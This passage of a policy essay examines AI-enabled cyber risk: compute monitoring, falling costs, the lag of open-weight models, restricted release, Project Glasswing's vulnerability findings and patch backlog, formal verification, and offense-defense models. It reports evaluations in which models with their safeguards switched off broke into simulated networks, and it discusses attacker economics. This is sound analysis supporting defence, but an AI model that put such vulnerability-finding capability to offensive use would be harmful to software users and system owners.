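Some monitoring is already possible because cloud companies record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power the chips draw. Software has identified AI training from this kind of data with 95% accuracy, but the test took place in a cooperative setting. Knowing that a customer is training a model also doesn't reveal whether the model is dangerous.

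For smaller models, the amount of compute is no guide to danger. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated the compute needed for fraud, disinformation and deepfake campaigns, and found that it was less than that needed for ordinary work such as transcribing customer service calls or predicting the shapes of proteins. A limit low enough to block the harmful campaigns would therefore also have blocked much of business and science. Puri did not study biological attacks, for which the result might differ, but a limit on compute would face the same problem with any misuse that a small model could support.

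### Why control over training wears off

Even a perfect limit on who can train a frontier model would protect against a given capability only for a time, because later models do the same things with less compute. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

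The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold a year on another. The table applies four of these rates to a task that costs $1 million today.

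| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | Time until it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $310,000 | $96,000 | 5.9 years |
| 4.7-fold | $213,000 | $45,000 | 4.5 years |
| 13-fold | $77,000 | $5,900 | 2.7 years |
| 24.5-fold | $41,000 | $1,700 | 2.2 years |

At any of these rates, the cost stops being a serious obstacle within about six years, roughly when on-chip metering might be in wide use. Metering could still help govern the frontier models of that time, but it would come too late to keep today's abilities scarce.

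These figures measure the cost of running models on tests, and an attack costs much more than that. Somebody trying to make a pathogen also needs DNA, equipment and practical skill, none of which gets 13 times cheaper each year. A lower price makes little difference to an attacker if the only capable models belong to companies that refuse the request, but it becomes dangerous when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

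### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a single index and identified when a public closed model had first matched each open one. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

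In cybersecurity, the gap seems to be longer. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, a little below two closed models from April, while the best closed models had reached 171. Some scores rest on only a few tests, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

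These estimates are closer than they appear, because they measure the gap on different dates. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3 only because another 29 days had passed. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, eight weeks before Epoch's newsletter, so a gap of six to seven months in October was more like four to five months at release. The gap at release is the one that matters to defenders, because their head start ends when the weights come out.

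Someone running a model at home has to wait longer for frontier capabilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less.

| | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cybersecurity, at release | 6–10 months |
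| AISI, recent models | Cybersecurity, at release | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, best open-weight model | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | General ability, models for consumer hardware | A year or less |

Puri's data on more than 5,000 open-weight models support this, showing that the model size needed for a given test score fell about tenfold in a year. If that rate applied to GLM-5.3, a model of equal ability would need about 22 gigabytes of memory by August 2027, which some gaming computers already have. This estimate is rough because Puri's older models were much weaker and developers can tune a small model to do well on tests without making it as useful as a larger one.

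The size of the gap probably depends partly on the chip controls. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, and they would presumably be closer to the frontier with more chips. If so, the controls delay them somewhat, even though some chips get through, and the sale of H200s shortens that delay. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without the controls.

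### Abilities that developers add after training

Developers of closed models usually test a new model for dangerous abilities before release and choose safeguards to match. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that these tests are becoming less reliable because a growing share of an AI system's ability comes from what people do with the model afterwards. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, which runs such tests.

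Goemans and colleagues describe three ways to improve a model's performance. First, a user can let the model work for longer on each problem. In one case, a model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models, including one of OpenAI's, when it had extra computing time. Second, a user can connect the model to tools and to other copies of itself. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a debugger, was the first AI agent to discover a previously unknown vulnerability. Third, an organisation can add something the developer never had, such as classified data. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

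All of these cost far less than training a frontier model, and a method for connecting a model to tools spreads freely once published. A model that was safe at release may therefore become dangerous months later without any change to its weights. If the model is hosted, its developer can retest it and tighten its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies people have already downloaded.

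One objection is that the underlying model still limits what tools and extra time can achieve, and that most of the impressive examples used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this and want to keep controls on models. They reply that weaker models keep improving too, so more people can reach a dangerous level even if the best results still need a frontier model. This seems right, and it means a larger N in the arithmetic of repeated attempts.

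Cloud companies could also monitor their customers by verifying identities, scanning some activity for signs of misuse or looking for unusual patterns of computing. Combining these signals looks more promising than relying on any one of them. However, privacy law, confidential business data and the cost of monitoring are all obstacles, and it is unclear whether misuse would need enough computing to stand out. Cloud monitoring also would not affect someone who runs a model on their own machine.

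### Restricted release

Access to a hosted model is a better chokepoint than chips in several ways. The developer sees every request, can ask who the customer is, and can cut off an abuser the same day. This is much the same position as a DNA supplier's, and the main difficulty for both is telling legitimate requests from harmful ones. A request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether the sender is checking their own software or planning to attack someone else's.

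Anthropic offers one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, offered to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access. This is like approving known customers for particular DNA sequences in advance. Having two versions lets Fable refuse more requests, because at least some of the people with a good reason to make them can apply to use Mythos.

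Each developer can restrict only its own models, though, and anyone can get around those restrictions once another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Suppose five developers have models with some dangerous ability, and each has a 10% chance of publishing the weights within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. Anyone can copy published weights, whereas a DNA supplier that doesn't screen has to fill dangerous customers' orders one at a time. Restrictions by only some developers are therefore worth less than screening by only some DNA suppliers, and their main benefit is delay.

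The earlier Claude Mythos Preview shows how long the delay can be. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find and report vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes the aim as a head start before attackers had similar models and concludes that GLM-5.3 ended it. The head start lasted between four and five months. Epoch's index still puts GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, so one could argue that it lasted a little longer.

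Z.ai had also briefly delayed a release, presenting GLM-5.3 on August 14 but holding back the weights. According to KIberblick, the company said that the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the model's protections first. The weights were public two weeks later. Fasano and colleagues found that the model came without meaningful safeguards, though they add that defenders can use it too.

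AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off for the test, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. In April, the best result had been against a small, weakly defended network. The two models now have a head start over open-weight models, but if that gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model with similar ability could appear in the first half of 2027.

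### Is a few months' delay worth having?

Suppose defenders get a new ability L months before attackers do, and need R months to protect against it. If R is no larger than L, the protection is ready by the time attackers get the ability. Otherwise, people are exposed for R − L months. For example, if defenders have a five-month lead but need eleven months to protect against the ability, people are exposed for six months.

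Supporters of restricted release can point out that each month of head start for defenders means one less month of exposure, and that each new model renews the head start. Restricting release also deprives society of fairly little, since most users get the general version in the meantime. Defenders can do some things only with early access to the best model, such as finding out which attacks it makes possible.

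Critics of delay argue that it draws attention away from resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Taking a month off R helps exactly as much as adding a month to L, and the gain is easier to keep. Faster patch distribution also helps against the next model, whereas extending the lead requires every capable developer to hold back each time. Restrictions can also slow defenders who don't get access, as safeguards did in the test of AI customer checks for DNA orders. In her essay against nonproliferation, Helen Toner emphasizes using the buffer. Goemans and colleagues consider resilience necessary alongside controls, because controls can't remove the risk entirely.

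Both sides are partly right, and they conflict only where money or political attention for one takes away from the other. The evidence so far suggests that R is the larger problem. In October 2026, after GLM-5.3 had become public, companies disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities, so defenders had evidently not finished their repairs when their head start ended. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, guesses that more people and money are going into repairs than before, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

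A lead of this length would be even less adequate in biology. The new American rules on DNA screening came out late, and phasing them in will take more than twice as long as the head start from Mythos Preview lasted. Open-weight models may lag by a different amount in biology than in cybersecurity, but the lag would have to exceed two years to cover both the delay in issuing the rules and the phase-in.

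## How cheaply can software flaws be confirmed and repaired?

Most of the time defenders need to protect software against a new AI ability goes to confirming vulnerabilities, writing patches and getting them installed. AI has made finding vulnerabilities much faster, but these later steps have sped up far less, at least where volunteers maintain the code.

### Proving that a flaw exists and proving that none remains

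One working demonstration proves that a program has a flaw. A researcher gives the program an input that makes it crash or expose data it should protect, and anyone with a copy of the program can repeat the test.

To show that a program has no flaws left, developers need an argument that covers every relevant input. A program that reads only 32 bytes, about five English words, has 2^256 possible inputs, or roughly 10^77. A computer that tried a trillion a second would need more than 10^57 years to try them all. Developers therefore test a sample, often by fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. If 100 million tests produce no failures, the 3/n rule suggests that at most about three in 100 million such inputs cause a failure. But an attacker picks inputs deliberately, so the risk may be much higher.

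Fuzzing also works best on flaws that make a program crash. In a logic bug, the program keeps running but breaks a rule its developers took for granted, for example by showing one customer another customer's orders. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of finding them with language models, of which the simplest worked best. To confirm a logic bug, someone still has to know what the program was supposed to do.

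### From discovery to installation

After someone finds a possible vulnerability, they or another researcher confirm it by reproducing it, and judge how serious it is. They then report it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the program's code. The maintainers write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else and release it. Finally, everyone who uses the program has to install the new version.

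By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days after discovery, or until around 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If maintainers release a patch on day 14, the details come out around day 59. If they take 100 days, a finder who followed the rule strictly would publish the details ten days before the patch.

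AI makes it less useful to keep a vulnerability secret while maintainers prepare a patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack. This leaves maintainers less time to release a patch and users less time to install it.

Developers sometimes fix a flaw in a project's main code but not in the released versions people use, so someone who installs every available update can still be running the flawed code (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). These missing fixes used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find, presumably for attackers as well.

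### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. About 50 partners ran the model on their own software, and Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

By late May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in the open-source code and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. If the unreviewed ones were similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

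About nine in ten of these software alarms were real, and each real one still had to be reported and patched. In DNA screening, by contrast, almost every alarm is false, so the work lies in sorting through them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were less than 90 days old, some patches came without a public notice and so were easy to miss, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, so it understates the time needed.

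Newer figures show progress but also a longer queue. The table covers flaws of every severity. Its May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and its November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
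| Share of reviewed findings that were real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched just over three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if they received no new reports.

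This estimate may be too pessimistic, because some maintainers will decide that a flaw isn't worth fixing and many reports were still recent in November. On the other hand, it counts a patch as soon as maintainers release it, even if few people have installed it.

### How far to trust the figures

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries in June but found it weird that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He said something about the data was "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

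Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal practice because publishing them would help attackers. Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later publishes the details, anyone can check whether they match the fingerprint. This makes it hard to change the record, but a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the finding was real.

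Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic. VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability information and so competes for some of the same customers. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported only 202 fixed flaws among 26,153 findings. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 217 fixed flaws, only 15 more, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September.

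The count of 217 understates the number of patches. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, explains that VulnCheck counted only ledger entries marked "fixed". Anthropic's dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The dashboard showed 421 patches when Garrity looked in September, so by that measure the increase by November was 208, not 15. Still, Garrity is right that two official records with such different totals are hard to audit.

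VulnCheck's doubts about the share of real findings are more convincing. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. The 94.2% figure also covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that review. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, but they then had to check these themselves. Anthropic acknowledges in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many of the reported findings duplicated others of its own, and it has since stopped counting the duplicates.

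Maintainers have also tended to rate findings as less severe than Claude did. Among the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. When nearly every report is marked urgent, the ratings do little to help overloaded maintainers decide which to read first.

In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings and ended up with one low-severity vulnerability. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Curl is unusually well tested, so results elsewhere are probably better.

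AI can also flood maintainers with useless reports from people who haven't checked them. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, by the security company AISLE, describes how curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because of AI-generated spam. Meanwhile, AISLE's own AI had found five genuine vulnerabilities in curl and all 12 of those just announced by OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Maintainers have to spend time on both kinds of report to tell them apart.

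VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or patches may have arrived in time, as the project intended, so the figure doesn't show whether Glasswing has done much good.

### Why firms patch their own code faster

Companies that fix their own software have moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the rate for Glasswing's open-source findings. The comparison is loose, since the customers' flaws may have been easier to fix and many companies were working at once. But a company can assign paid staff to a flaw the day it finds one, without waiting for a volunteer to reply.

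Firefox is open-source, but its developer, Mozilla, has paid staff. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high severity. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 in a single release, Firefox 150, while testing Mythos Preview. So open-source software can be repaired quickly if enough people are available to do the work.

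Checking findings carefully before reporting them also seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanner that checks every finding and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These results are self-reported and the sample is small, and such careful checking would be hard to sustain for tens of thousands of findings.

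AI can also write patches. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has tested open-source software since 2016 and found tens of thousands of bugs. Google acknowledges that finding more vulnerabilities adds to maintainers' work, and is turning to automated patches to reduce it (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*).

A patch is harder to confirm than a flaw. It might block the input that demonstrated the flaw but let a similar one succeed, or it might break something else. Maintainers therefore have to review an automated patch unless there is an easy way to show that it works for every input.

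### Replacing tests with proofs

Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that software has a stated property. It starts with a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do, and a mathematical model of the computer that runs it.

Suppose a program copies a file into a fixed area of memory, one byte at a time, and must never write past the end. A proof of this first shows that the program starts inside the area, and then that if it is inside the area before a step, it is still inside afterwards. So the program never writes past the end, whatever the file contains, and nobody has to test every possible file.

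Another program, the proof checker, goes through every step of the argument. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an excellent task for language models. A model may write nonsense, but the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker is small and itself verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get through. By contrast, a person has to spend time checking every mistaken bug report.

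Writing proofs used to be extremely slow. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts its verification at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 435 lines of code per person per year. Proofcraft (2026) completed two more proofs for a common family of newer processors in 2024 and 2025. In August it finished the next, which shows that seL4 on those processors prevents programs from learning information without authorisation.

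In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) concludes that verification no longer requires years of expert effort for each project.

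The team saved effort by reusing tests as specifications. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has small test programs that pass generated inputs to its code and check for failures. Claude had to prove that these programs could never fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the result covers 239 test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

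Some of the programs could fail at first, so no valid proof was possible. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project.

The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the gain. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways. Even so, no team of human experts could have written proofs for 123 libraries nearly this fast.

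### What the proofs cover

Each proof shows that one compiled test program, running alone on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes. It will not crash, misuse memory or fail any of the checks written into the test. Some tests also check results, such as whether compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, and in those cases the proof covers that property too.

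*Pre-QED* (2026) examines what has to be right for such a proof to mean anything.

| The proof depends on | What it could otherwise miss |
|---|---|
| The test program | Code that the test never runs, or a wrong result that it doesn't check for |
| The model of the processor and Linux | Real hardware or a real operating system that behaves differently |
| The proof checker and the computer it runs on | An invalid proof that the checker accepts |

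The test program is probably the weakest of these foundations. Developers wrote the tests to find crashes, not to describe everything the library should do, and *Pre-QED* questions whether they are suitable as specifications. A library could pass every proof and still accept a forged signature if no test checks for that. Logic bugs are therefore a problem for proofs as well as for fuzzing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the main difficulty. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the argument holds regardless.

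Experience with verified software fits this view. AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and a researcher then ran 105 million fuzzing tests on it. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that the tests found two bugs, both outside the verified part. *Keel* (2026) describes another verified program, which checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. That program did not crash in about 64 million fuzzing tests, while the same tests found several bugs in an unverified alternative. Such tests can show whether a proof's assumptions hold on a real computer, though they don't strengthen the proof.

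A sound proof that a program is secure rules out every attack within the proof's scope, however many people try. But if the specification is wrong, every copy of the program can have the same flaw.

Each proof also applies to a particular compiled program, so someone has to prove the program again if a maintainer changes the code or compiles it for a different kind of processor. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what two companies believe to be the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. It appeared eight days after Anthropic's announcement, so the gap between the modelled computers and the ones people use may close fairly quickly.

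Small, widely used pieces of code are the best place to start formal verification. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor recommends choosing codebases of fewer than 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. Larger systems will need other protection for longer. A verified library protects users only after the programs that depend on it switch to the new version and those users install the update.

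Proving software correct does not protect people from being deceived. At one of Glasswing's partner banks, an attacker took over a customer's email account, made fake phone calls and tried to transfer $1.5 million. Even perfectly verified payment software could have sent the money as instructed, but Mythos Preview helped the bank stop the payment.

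## How spread out are the targets, and can they be protected directly?

A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. How quickly targets can be protected depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether one change can protect many of them.

### What one change can protect

| Target | Number | Who can change it | What one change protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with highly enriched uranium | About 85 | Governments and operators | One site |
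| Euro notes | 31.3 billion | One issuer | Every new note of that design |
| Cloud services | Run by a limited number of providers | The provider | Every customer of the service |
| Other computers and devices | Billions | Millions of separate owners | Only devices whose owners install it |
| People | More than 8 billion | Each person | Mostly one person at a time |

A stronger fence at one nuclear site does not protect the others, which is tolerable only because there are so few sites. There are almost four euro notes for every person in the world, but the notes are easier to protect than people because a single issuer designs them all.

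A cloud provider can repair its own software for every customer at about the same time, but nobody can do that for a factory's 15-year-old control system or a server that a small firm has forgotten it owns. Suppose a billion computers need a patch, and half of those still without it get it each month. After six months, more than 98% are patched, but almost 16 million are not.

Computers that run the same program share its flaws, so one attack can work on all of them, but one patch can also fix them all. People similarly share a lack of immunity to a new virus, but they have no equivalent of a patch. A vaccine has to be manufactured, kept cold and given to each person separately at a clinic, and each person has to agree to take it.

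Central control is also risky because one failure can affect many computers at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and an attacker who controlled such a system could do more damage. CSET warns that AI could also concentrate too much information or control in a few high-risk targets.

### When attackers and defenders both search harder

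AI helps both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that when both sides increase their efforts together, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

In their model, a system has N vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender misses a share (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect to know about

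A × (N − D)/N

vulnerabilities that the defender doesn't. If N is 100 and each side finds 20, the attacker has 16 to use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. Beyond that point the number falls, because the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker alone. When both sides find all 100, the attacker has none.

The model counts a vulnerability as closed once the defender finds it, but many may stay open after that. In November 2026, only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reported were known to have a patch. The model can allow for this by assuming that defenders repair only a share p of what they find. If both sides find x vulnerabilities, the attacker is then left with x(1 − px/N).

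| Each side finds | Left for the attacker if defenders repair everything they find | If they repair half | If they repair one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 50 of 100 | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 80 of 100 | 16 | 48 | 72 |
| 100 of 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

The attacker's total peaks at x = N/(2p). If p is below one half, that peak lies beyond N, so defenders never reach the point where more searching helps them. One in eight is too pessimistic as a long-run figure, because many of the Glasswing reports were recent. Even so, whether more searching comes to favour defenders depends at least as much on repairs as on discovery.

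Two other assumptions bias the model, one towards defence and the other towards attack. The first is that no new vulnerabilities appear, whereas real developers write new code every day. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the balance would decisively favour defence if defenders could find a large majority of their vulnerabilities faster than new ones appeared. The second is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Both sides seem likely to use similar AI tools when a handful of models lead the field, and they would then tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

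Defenders do not always gain the advantage when both sides scale up. Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider a ship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If it fires two at each missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, 1% of the missiles get through on average. That means one missile out of 100 but ten out of 1,000, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. DNA screening is more like missile defence than software repair is, because suppliers have to check every order afresh, whereas a software repair stops every later attempt to use the same flaw.

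### Organisations that don't keep up

A model that assumes both sides invest is little help in understanding a defender who doesn't. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call firms with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. These figures probably exaggerate the problem a little, since a small firm whose laptops update automatically may never have written a policy.

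In 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many users had not installed it.

Equifax, an American credit agency, failed to patch one old application. The software's developers had announced the flaw in March, and Equifax had warned its staff and patched other systems within days. Attackers got in through the unpatched application in May, stayed until late July and took records on about 148 million Americans. Years before, auditors had told the company to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory of its systems.

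Most firms with poor security have escaped damage like this. Murphy and Stone attribute this largely to a shortage of skilled attackers, who had better targets. An attack with a 10% chance of earning $20,000 is worth $2,000 on average. A criminal won't attempt it if it takes $5,000 of skilled work, but will if AI can do the same job for $200. AI may also remove some of the habits and clues that investigators use to identify attackers, so fear of arrest would deter fewer people.

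This part of their argument is convincing even if AI finds no new vulnerabilities, because attackers could do plenty of harm with flaws that already have patches. Better tools are also likely to reach these firms late. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that the largest organisations will gain most from automated defence, and says attackers can exploit slow, compliance-driven security departments.

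Some trailing firms could get out of this position by moving their email, files and payments to services that a large provider updates for them. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that large technology companies' security spending partly protects their customers. But many firms also run custom software, which no outside provider will patch.

### The price of searching everything

Even careful defenders may be unable to afford the best AI across their whole attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could get in or do harm. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the most powerful AI abilities increasingly take a lot of computing power to run. Attackers, by contrast, can concentrate on one part of the attack surface.

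Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $10,000 and a company runs 500 programs. Searching them all would cost the company $5 million. An attacker can search five of them for $50,000 and may need only one success.

Falling prices won't fully solve this. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye found, the $5 million search would cost about $385,000 a year later, but by then the attacker could be using a better model that finds flaws the older one misses. Sharing the work helps more. If 1,000 companies run the same program, they can split the cost of one search at $10 each, and a repair protects them all. The argument in *Tipping the Scales* is therefore strongest for custom software and, if somebody organises the sharing, weakest for widely used code.

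CNAS also warns that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI better than defenders can, because attackers lose little when an attack fails, while a defensive tool that wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers causes the same kind of harm as an attack. It adds that AI could eventually carry out whole attacks without people, at machine speed.

In September 2025 the think tank described such abilities as nascent and judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. That judgement was soon out of date, because by late 2026 two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network. However, the simulation had no staff who might notice and respond.

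### What defenders have on their side

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The arguments for defenders include that they design the networks being attacked, can monitor them, can prepare backups, and outnumber attackers. An attack also takes time, and the attacker may have to get through every layer of defence. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others, so there is no single answer for the whole field.

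Time may be the most useful of these advantages. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) distinguishes two ways to layer defences. In a blockade, the defender hopes that no attacker will get through every layer. In a delay strategy, any layer may fail, as long as the layers together slow the attacker enough for somebody to notice.

If defenders have a 20% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour, an attack that takes ten hours has an 89% chance of being noticed before it ends. An AI that does the same work in one hour cuts that chance to 20%. Defenders can restore it by detecting intruders ten times as fast, which AI may let them do, or by adding obstacles that a faster attacker can't speed up, such as a mandatory wait before anyone can delete backups. CSET thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers by imposing such delays and obstacles, if AI can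 reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm defenders.

### The National Academies' judgement

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders in the longer term. Attackers can use AI to speed up finding flaws, writing code to exploit them and deceiving staff. Defenders have to confirm alerts, agree on a response across several teams and install patches without breaking anything, all of which is harder to speed up.

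The paper argues that limits on access to models and chips may give defenders time but are unlikely to last as the technology spreads. In the longer term, AI could let defenders continuously search for flaws, repair them, prove software correct and watch for intruders, instead of relying on occasional checks. This would give defenders an advantage that attackers would find hard to copy, because defenders know their own systems better than outsiders do.

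The near-term prediction has better support because it fits the unpatched Glasswing reports and the wave of critical vulnerabilities that companies disclosed in October 2026. The longer-term prediction depends on investment and coordination, and there isn't yet a good way to tell whether it is coming true. The National Academies note that there is no widely accepted method for measuring what AI can do in attack or defence.

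The present has been compared to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when people connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Better software practices, reporting rules and a cybersecurity profession followed, but only after serious incidents. This history suggests that security will improve again, though perhaps not quickly.

### Protecting people from an epidemic

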